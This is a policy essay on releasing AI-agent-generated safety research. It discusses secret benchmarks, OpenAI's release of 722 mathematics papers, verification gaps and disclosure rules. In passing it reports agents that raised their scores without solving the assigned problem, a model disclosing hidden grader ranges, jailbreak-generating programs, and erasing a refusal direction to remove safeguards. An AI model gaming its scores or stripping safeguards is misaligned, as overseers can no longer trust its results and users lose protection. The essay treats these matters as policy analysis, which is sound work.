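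However, automated researchers could increase the volume of text about misbehaviour, because agents that run thousands of experiments on misbehaving models produce far more of it than people do. Their owners could publish the findings normally and put the raw transcripts in marked, password-protected archives, which crawlers are less likely to collect. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* raises the further worry that models may learn from published research how people test them.

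### What secret tests cost

Outsiders can find mistakes in a test only if they can see it. When OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some scoring programs rejected correct answers for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

OpenAI then recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents did much of the checking, and five engineers reviewed each task that an initial filter had flagged. OpenAI could check the tasks because they were public.

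A private safety test could contain similar mistakes for years. Its scoring program might count a polite evasion as honest, for example, and the company would have little reason to look for an error that made its model seem safer. Other researchers could not run the same test items, so if their own test gave a different result, they would not know whether the models or the tests differed.

Companies also leave out information that would not spoil a test. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 documents about AI evaluations. Only 13% of the documents stated how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and none addressed all five ways a score can become inflated. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify the documents, so these figures are rough.

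### Which parts can be open

| Part of the evaluation | Publish while the test is in use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and how its makers built it | Yes | Others can criticise the design and write their own version |
| Scores, number of items and testing effort | Yes | They reveal no answers |
| General scoring rules | Usually | Readers can find errors, but rules for a single item may reveal its answer |
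| Program that generates new items | Usually, if a separate private test exists | Developers can train on what it produces |
| Items, answers and full transcripts | No | Models can memorise them, and similar items may become easier too |

Scoring rules also need care because models can learn them. One task in a test of coding agents asked for a piece of choral music without specifying how high or low each voice could go. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave the exact ranges that the hidden scoring program checked.

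A public-domain default could therefore exempt a test's items, answers and transcripts while the test is in use and release them when it is retired. Researchers could then check old results for mistakes. The replacement test would need new kinds of situations as well as new wording, because models trained on the retired items might do better on anything that closely resembled them.

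## Can outsiders check and use what is released?

Even a default that exempted test items would release a lot of methods, code, logs and scores. This material would help outsiders only if they could tell which results were sound and had the means to use them. Mathematics is the best-documented case of a mass release. It is an easier case than safety research because a computer can check a proof.

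### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, nearly all of them written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts fell into 372 groups, each reporting progress on an open problem. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

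OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems tried. They guess that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, excluding failed attempts. If the model also spent three hours on each unsolved problem, it used about 32 hours for every result.

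One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Other papers were barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved, but said the paper would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

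OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error was in one paper and that the other two used its construction. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. But when hundreds of papers appear together and build on each other, a mistake can spread to other papers before anyone has read the one it came from. For example, a 62-page proof in the release, about which equations have solutions in fractions, depended on two other new papers that nobody had yet confirmed.

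OpenAI did not name a licence in its announcement. In August, it had released ten proofs under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, according to Quartz (2026). Text the model wrote alone probably has no copyright in the United States, so a licence matters little there, but a British publisher that wanted to reprint the October papers would have more reason to ask for one.

The August release was also easier to check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a computer-checkable version of every proof. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this excludes the cost of training the model and the human work. Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI also did not say how many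 other problems the model had failed to solve. The October release gave that number but included computer-checkable proofs for fewer than half of the papers.

### What a computer check can settle

OpenAI provided these proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the company or have access to its model. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts (about 42%) in Lean.

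Lean cannot check whether a theorem written in it is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover all numbers that meet two conditions, but the author mistypes one condition so that no number meets both. Lean will accept the proof, even though the theorem applies to no numbers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns about such translation errors.

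As of 10 October, someone outside OpenAI had repeated the computer check on its release, but nobody had confirmed that the Lean theorems matched the original problems. Confirming the match takes much less work than checking a proof. The theorem about prime numbers, for example, is nine lines long in Lean and uses a standard definition, while the paper runs to 199 pages.

The other 58% of the papers needed expert readers. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these might contain mistakes. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described the correctness of similar work as "hard to establish without expert review". Lee notes that reviewing a long technical paper can take years.

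### What mathematicians asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group. The group is independent of OpenAI, although TechSpot reports that the company helped assemble it. The group had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, and a clear plurality supported its recommendations. The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

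| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept earlier versions public, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and average computing use for the whole release |
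| Provide computer-checkable proofs where possible, and state which papers lack them | Provided them for about 42% of papers and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Said that the model had tried about 4,000 |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
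| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders cannot use | Declined |

The group wanted the company to do as much of the preparation as its models could. A language model can easily improve a badly written proof or search for earlier papers with similar ideas. If the company does this once, hundreds of readers don't each have to. The group also wanted existing nonprofits to decide how to spend the companies' money, so that a company would not choose which of its own results people studied.

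Most of these recommendations would suit safety research, but the last one would not, because a company has to run safety experiments on unreleased models before it decides whether to release them. The group made that recommendation because it feared a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

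### Why safety results are harder to check

A proof is valid however many attempts the model needed to find it, so the failed attempts matter only to people who want to know how good the model is. In safety research, readers also need to know the number of attempts to judge whether the claim itself is true.

Suppose an agent tests 150 training methods, none of which works. It scores each one on 200 new scenarios in which the original model is honest 70% of the time. Chance will move each score by about 3 points in either direction. On average, the highest of the 150 scores will be about 79%, which looks like a useful improvement, but the same method would score about 70% on a fresh test. Readers who see only the winning method, its code and its score cannot tell that it does nothing, but they would ask for a fresh test if they knew that the agent had tried 150 methods.

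The score also has to measure whether the agent solved the problem. In mathematics, an agent can pass Lean's check only by producing a valid proof of the stated theorem, but some of Anthropic's agents raised their scores without solving their assigned problem.

Even a test with definite answers can be badly wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists reviewed apparent model failures on widely used tests and found that most came from wrong reference answers, grading mistakes or unclear questions. After they corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one test and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. Part of the rise may come from dropping questions, but the original scores clearly understated the model's ability. Mistakes in an honesty test are harder to identify and correct, because physicists could agree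 on most of the answers, while experts may disagree about whether a model's evasive reply to a user counts as deception.

Outsiders learn less from confirming a safety experiment than from confirming a proof, because a safety method that works on one model may fail on the next, while a theorem stays true wherever people use it.

### How often AI-science systems release enough to check

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that carry out research, mostly in computing and AI. They screened 125 candidates and examined 24 working systems in detail, recording what the makers of each had released.

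| What the makers provided | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or a record of the run | 38% |
| Any method of checking that a finding was new | 38% |

Random seeds are the numbers that fix the chance elements of an experiment, such as the order of the training examples. Without the seeds or a record of the run, someone who gets a different result may not know whether the original was wrong or just lucky. Ding and colleagues call the shortage of such evidence the "verification gap".

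Nine of the systems could move from one experiment's results to a new experiment without human help. In seven, the cycle was a mechanical rerun, and nothing outside the system confirmed its conclusions. The eighth system's makers said it had a real check, but no outsider had verified this. The ninth, which tested its ideas with physical measurements, predates language-model agents.

The percentages come from a small sample of published systems and cover AI research in general, not safety research. Two reviewers also agreed less often about novelty checks than about what the makers had released. But Anthropic's two safety studies fit the pattern, since the company released code for both and did not list the agents' full logs among the released items.

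The gap is avoidable. Ding and colleagues describe the "Robot Scientist" projects of the 2000s, in which laboratory robots studied yeast genes and recorded their hypotheses in a form other computers could read. Agents' logs already contain much of what a checker needs, so their makers could often close part of the gap by publishing them.

### Does openness bring enough checkers?

Supporters of openness expect many outside readers to find mistakes that a company's own staff would miss or have reasons to ignore. The October release is some evidence for this. People outside OpenAI could examine the papers within hours, repeat the computer checks and start building on the results. If OpenAI had only announced the results, as it did with some earlier ones, nobody else could have done any of this.

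But readers choose what to check. A proof about prime numbers attracts experts because it is famous and confirming it brings prestige. Few people would have a reason to check the 843rd of 1,601 training methods for small models. Academics also advance their careers by being first. At a meeting in October, 32 mathematicians recommended changing this, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that turning an AI-made proof into readable mathematics should count as an important contribution. AI safety would need a similar change, so that researchers get credit for repeating an experiment and reporting that it failed.

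Opponents of unchecked releases fear that good results will be lost among bad ones, and that people will trust some of the bad ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company releases 1,000 methods, of which 100 work, and outsiders have time to test 50. Their test passes every method that works, but also 10% of those that don't. The company could first remove most of the failures with its own checks, leaving 90 methods that work and 100 that don't.

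| | Outsiders pick 50 from all 1,000 | Outsiders pick 50 from the 190 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Working methods that pass | 5 | 24 |
| Useless methods that pass | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 47% | 10% |

If the company released 10,000 methods without sorting them, outsiders would still find only about five that worked, because they can check only a limited number. Almost half of the methods that passed would be useless, yet a developer could cite one of them and its independent test as evidence that its model was safe.

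This is a good argument for sorting results before releasing them, but a weaker one for keeping the rest secret. The company can publish the 190 methods as its main release and put the other 810 in a separate archive, marked as failed or unchecked. Other researchers could then look for good methods the company had wrongly rejected, or embarrassing findings it had filed under failures.

AI systems could do some of the checking. They are already good at finding bugs in code or missing steps in an argument, but their judgment is less reliable where nothing outside the model can confirm it. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof cannot tell whether the model that wrote it or the one that rejected it is right. In an older chemistry project that Ding and colleagues cite, GPT-4 could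 not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. Checkers built on similar models may also miss the same errors as the agents they check. AI checkers are most useful for deciding what people should examine first.

### What a usable release needs

A public-domain default that required only a paper would increase the number of papers but leave readers unable to check them. To check a typical safety experiment, readers would need the following.

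| Material | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code, settings and the exact version of the model | Repeat the experiment |
| Training data and random seeds | Find out whether a different result comes from chance, the data or the method |
| The model's answers and the score for each | Look for grading mistakes without running the model again |
| Failed attempts | Avoid repeating them, and see where a method stops working |
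| A record of selection | Judge how much of the winning score is luck |
| A note of who has checked what | Decide how far to rely on the result |
| Computing power, and access to the model where necessary | Repeat the work and test the method elsewhere |

The record of selection is probably the most useful thing to release for the effort it takes. It shows how many methods the agents tried, what rule they used to choose the winner, and whether they fixed that rule before seeing the scores. Software can produce most of it automatically. The August study of ten faults already froze each agent's description of its method before any results came in. But a company could run a search several times and publish only the record of the best one, so the count of methods has to cover every search the company ran on the question.

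Records of failed attempts also need some preparation. Thousands of pages of raw logs are of little use to someone who has only an afternoon to read them, even if they are public. A short entry for each attempt, with the idea, the score and the likely reason it failed, would let readers search the collection and open the full log only when they need it.

Computing power is the hardest thing to supply. The Leiden Declaration holds that understanding a proof should require no proprietary knowledge or equipment, at least in principle. Safety experiments on small public models can come close to this standard, but experiments on a company's unreleased model cannot, because outsiders would need the company to run their tests or let them do so under supervision.

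A company that had to pay for all this might publish less or do less research. The advisory group suggested matching the support to the importance and complexity of the results. For safety research, every release could include the code and the record of selection, which cost little. Outside teams could repeat only the experiments that a developer or regulator planned to rely on. Independent nonprofits could choose those experiments, as with the mathematics funding, so that a company did not pay only for checks it expected to pass.

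## What rules lie between full release and secrecy?

A company can delay releasing a result, release only part of it, or show it only to certain people. These rules differ mainly in who decides and how they fail.

### Release after a fixed delay

The simplest rule sets a date by which the holder of a result must publish it. Until then, the holder may keep it private for any reason. Nobody has to judge how valuable or dangerous the result is, so the rule is as easy to apply to a thousand results as to one. But dangerous results must also be published by the date, and harmless ones can stay private while people could be using them.

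A release deadline also means little unless somebody enforces it. US law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to list each trial in a public register and post its results within a year of finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials and had still posted no results for 36%. The regulator could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. The researchers could count the missing results because the register listed the trials from the start. A deadline for AI-made research would need a similar register.

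### Early warning for those who can fix a weakness

In software security, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes after it passes, even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. It waits another 30 if the maker fixes the flaw in time, so that users can install the fix, and allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

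Deadlines seem to get flaws fixed faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that makers were about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. Makers fixed the flaws that Project Zero reported in an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though other improvements in the industry may explain part of the fall.

Ninety days is often long enough for a developer to add a filter to a model on its own servers. But the weakness would remain after the deadline if removing it required a new model, or if people had already downloaded the current one.

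A finder may also need to warn many companies, because a disguised request that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with five companies and 64% with 50. But if the finder warns only the five largest companies, smaller developers learn of the weakness at the same time as attackers.

### Structured access

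Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release, the operator of a hosted model can still watch how people use it, limit or revoke their access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The operator can do none of this with a copy that someone downloads. In one experiment Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200.

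Structured access suits research results that people can use without having a copy. For example, an outside team could send its model to a private test and receive a score. Structured access doesn't suit a training method, because nobody can take back an explanation once a reader has understood it.

Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who gets access to models. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody checks them. Regulators have more authority but are slow, and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body. The case for independence is at least as strong for research tools, because an owner might admit only friendly researchers and could read the access logs to see what its critics and competitors were working on. An outside host could run the tool and keep those logs from the owner.

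### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they agreed to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- attempts to break into models or tamper with them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons

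The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also describes plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum.

Sharing is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much of it happens. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the arrangement works. The arrangement also leaves out a large part of the industry. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that the Forum includes no startups or smaller companies, nor SpaceXAI.

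Antitrust law is another limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". The Forum's director told Congress that members had been cautious about even discussing how to spot distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a competitor's model, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security explains that US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and that companies may wait months for an official opinion. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their 2025 joint exercise.

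The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about six listed risks. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to share such information, and this protection would not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

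The bill would cover only some safety research. One of the listed risks is losing the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, so a method for detecting deception would probably qualify, but one for reducing sycophancy probably would not. Companies that receive information would also need controls limiting its use for other purposes, which would be difficult for a training method that makes a product better as well as safer.

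The bill also protects agreements to delay new models if the companies notify the Justice Department first. Such exemptions are much more controversial. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also warned AI companies about sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

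Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to publish a safety method faces little risk under it. Competitors that agree to withhold a class of results face more risk, even when every group would be better off if all of them did.

### Graded disclosure

Navaie combines several of these rules in a ladder with four levels:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
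| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous details such as attack prompts, and with a record of why they are missing |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders only |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

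A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would decide on each restriction, although a company could use its own safety team in place of the expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether removing some details would be enough, which level applies, and when it will review the decision. Its members would sign a public log. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new.

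This procedure is sensible for a study that took a team several months, but it would be too slow for research by agents. Suppose a company wanted to withhold a tenth of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study, and a committee of three spent two hours reviewing each one. The reviews would take about 960 hours of the reviewers' time, or half a person's working year, for research that took a few days. The committee would have to review similar results in groups. Also, the questions are about misuse, so a company would need a different test to withhold something for commercial reasons.

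### What the law already requires

Current law makes AI companies report on their models. It does not make them release their research.

| Law | Main duties | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Technical documentation for general-purpose models. For the most capable, also risk evaluations, safeguards and reports of serious incidents. The code adds a safety framework and a report on each model | Mainly the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to manage risk |
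| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | For the largest developers, a safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports (usually within 15 days), and summaries of catastrophic risk from models used internally | The public sees the framework and model reports. The state's emergency office receives the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a new state office |

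Suppose a company's agents find a training method that greatly reduces deception, and the company uses it in its next model. Under these laws, it might have to report that it tested the model for deception and describe its safeguards in general terms. It would not have to publish the method, the code or the 149 methods that did worse. If it never used the method in a model, it would usually have nothing to report.

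Navaie observes that the EU rules cover organisations and reports on finished models, while the research behind a safety claim comes earlier. A company could follow the EU code in full without anyone independent repeating its experiments. Reporting duties may still encourage safety research. Felstead notes that the EU's duties raise the standard of safety practice across companies in a coordinated way, and a company that has to evaluate its models needs good tests.

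A rule for research could borrow from SB 53, which lets a company remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published documents. But the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Companies sometimes tell governments more than the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings on new capabilities or on early findings from a company's own attempts to break its safeguards. Those briefings may help officials, but they give other researchers nothing to use.

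### Public money and private duties

A funder can require openness by contract. Researchers who dislike the condition can turn down the money, and the funder can stop paying those who break it. But, as with open-access mandates, the condition does not apply to work that companies fund themselves, which includes most experiments on the most capable models.

A legal duty to disclose could cover those experiments, but US companies would probably challenge it as a seizure of their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the government disclose safety data about pesticides. It held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. But the government owed nothing for data a company had submitted knowing that disclosure was a condition of selling the pesticide.

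A duty that covered only future research and gave companies something they wanted in return would therefore be easier to defend than one that took results they already had. A government could attach such a condition to contracts for AI services or to time on public supercomputers. This would cover some private research without a general law, although companies that didn't need the contracts or the computing time could refuse.

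### Paying for openness

Funders can also pay companies to publish. In the worked example, a company lost 0.5 by sharing a method that was worth 6.4 to everyone else, so a payment of 0.6 would have made sharing worthwhile for the company. But it is hard to know which results are worth paying for.

A prize works best when the funder can describe the problem and recognise a solution. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report the information it has. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Today, agents could send a similar contest tens of thousands of entries. Judges could handle that many if a held-out test ranked the entries, but much less easily if they had to read an argument in each one.

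Under a purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a product that meets certain conditions. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumonia vaccines that manufacturers would sell cheaply to poor countries. Governments could make a similar promise for an open tool that detects hidden instructions in the text an agent reads. But the funder has to specify the product before anyone makes it, and a tool that met a specification from 2026 might be useless against the attacks of 2028.

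Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. In 1839, the French government gave Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son lifetime pensions in return for the details of his photographic process, which it then made public. More recently, Optimism, a blockchain project, has rewarded the makers of free software that its users relied on. For safety research, a fund could pay a method's owner according to how many developers had adopted it. This avoids Arrow's problem of selling information that buyers cannot inspect, because the method is already public when the fund sets a price.

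A company will publish in the hope of later payment only if it trusts the fund to pay, so the fund would need money in hand and clear rules. The fund would also have to divide the reward. Tomašev and colleagues expect research tasks to pass between many agents and institutions, each with a claim to payment for its part. For a safety method, the people who wrote the benchmark may deserve as much as the company that ran the agents.

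### A workable default

A public-domain default could combine the most useful parts of these rules. The periods in the table are judgments that a funder or legislature could change after trying them.

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-relevant output of experiments that AI agents ran or wrote up, even if a person directed them |
| Who must follow it | Anyone using public money for the research, and companies that accept it by contract or pledge. A law could extend it later |
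| What to release | The result, the code and data needed to check it, and a record of all attempts, with any copyright and patent rights waived |
| Normal deadline | 30 days after the agents finish for publicly funded work. For company-funded work, 90 days, or a year for a dataset that was expensive to build |
| Reasons for withholding longer | Serious misuse, privacy, or a test that is still in use |
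| Burden of proof | On the holder. If it gives no written reason, it must publish |
| Reviewer | A panel that a funder or public body appoints, whose members have no financial ties to the holder. It has 30 days to decide |
| Time limit | Six months. The holder can apply again with up-to-date evidence |
| Public record | An entry within a week of finishing the work, with the type of output, the release date and, later, any reason for withholding |

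The scope includes work that people directed, so a company could not escape the rule by having someone steer the agents. The holder's label would not determine whether a result was safety research. Toh and Jain apply a similar principle to models, under which a model's stated purpose cannot put it in a less restricted category than its capabilities call for. The rule would cover any result that a company uses to make a model safer or cites as evidence that a model is safe.

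A company that funds research would get a head start without having to give a reason. It could use the method in its own products before competitors see it, which would preserve part of its incentive to do the research. After that, commercial loss would not justify secrecy. Some research would still stop, especially at small firms that depend on selling safety tools. A funder could buy out their most useful results.

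Companies will also want to withhold methods that could speed up AI capabilities. The panel could treat that risk as serious misuse only if the company agreed not to use the method to build more capable models itself.

The public record would let outsiders see how much a company is withholding. Each entry would include a hash, a short code calculated from the files. Nobody can work out the files from the code, but changing even one character of a file produces a different code. When the company publishes the files, readers can check that it has not altered or replaced them. Project Zero has kept a record of this kind since 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the product and the deadline but does not describe the flaw.

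If a weakness is dangerous, even naming the affected system could help attackers. The public entry could then record only that the company is withholding a weakness, and the panel would hold the details.

### The default applied to four results

A method that reduces sycophancy would help almost nobody cause harm, so the company would have no reason to give the panel for withholding it. After 90 days, the company would publish the method with its code and training data, along with short entries on the other attempts to fix the same fault. A university that found the method with a public grant would have 30 days to publish.

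For a private test set, the exemption for tests in use would cover the items and answers, but the design and scores would still come out on the normal deadline. Mistakes in a secret test can last for years, so the panel would send someone to read a sample of items and check the scoring program. The items would become public if the company stopped using the test or could not show at a six-month review that the test was still in use.

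Suppose an agent writes a program that generates new jailbreaks, and they work on models from four companies. The holder would warn all four immediately and, after 90 days, publicly describe the weaknesses they had fixed. It would keep the program private as long as it defeated widely used models, but an independent host could let approved developers run it against their own models. At each six-month review, the panel would assess how likely attackers were to have something similar already, as the release rule for dual-use results requires. If similar programs were easy to find, withholding this one would mainly hurt small developers, who could not test their models with it.

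An interpretability tool examines a model's internal activity to work out how the model reaches its answers. Outsiders with a copy of the tool could look for signs of deception without relying on the company's account. But these tools can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models each depended on a single internal pattern to refuse harmful requests, and that erasing it made them comply. That technique requires a copy of the model, and people can already remove safety training from open models cheaply in other ways, so the general tool should usually come out on the normal deadline. The panel could hold back a detailed map of one particular model's safeguards, especially if attackers might steal that model. If outsiders cannot download a model, releasing the tool would be of little use to them unless the company let approved researchers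 run it on its own servers.

### Would the exceptions swallow the rule?

A company's lawyers could describe almost any result as a misuse risk. A method for making models more honest also shows how to make them less honest, and attackers can use a list of failed attacks to decide what to skip. If the panel accepted arguments like these, the default would cover only the results that companies were happy to publish anyway.

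The time limit and the burden of proof make weak claims harder to sustain, because a company must show evidence every six months that the danger remains. The public record would also show if one company withheld far more than others with similar research, such as 60% of its results compared with their 10%. The panel could then take away that company's 90-day head start to discourage repeated weak claims.

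A company could still leave results off the record, and random checks are the best way to catch this. Suppose its agents ran 1,600 experiments and it left out 5% of them. An auditor who picked 60 experiments at random from the company's computing logs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing. A funder can require its grantees to hand over those logs, and a regulator could do so by law, but a company that has only made a voluntary pledge can refuse. The objection is therefore much stronger against a voluntary default than against one backed by a contract or statute.

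### Would reviewers be independent and fast enough?

Few people understand this research well enough to judge it, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. The companies are also building their own institutions. OpenAI said in September it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan a standards body without government oversight. Such a body might write good technical standards, but if it also ruled on exceptions, the companies would be judging their own requests.

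Government reviewers would have different biases. Security officials get blamed for a harmful release but seldom for keeping a useful result secret, and US officials in the Second World War tended to leave secrecy orders in place. A review panel could include security experts, outside safety researchers and people from small developers, who would gain from openness. It could publish its reasons and any dissents. A different panel could decide on renewals, so that nobody would have to admit a mistake to end a restriction. These measures don't guarantee independence, but they would make bias easier to spot than when a company decides alone.

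Most results would never reach the panel, because the holder would have no reason to ask for an exception. For the rest, the panel could consider similar results together, use AI systems to sort the requests, and charge companies a fee to pay for more reviewers.

The rule must also cover cases where the panel misses its deadline. Automatic release would sometimes publish something dangerous, but automatic secrecy would reward companies for flooding the panel with requests. One option is to keep a result private until the panel decides if the holder claims it could contribute to mass harm, and to require publication 30 days after the panel's deadline in all other cases. A company that falsely claimed mass harm to gain time would lose its head start on later results.
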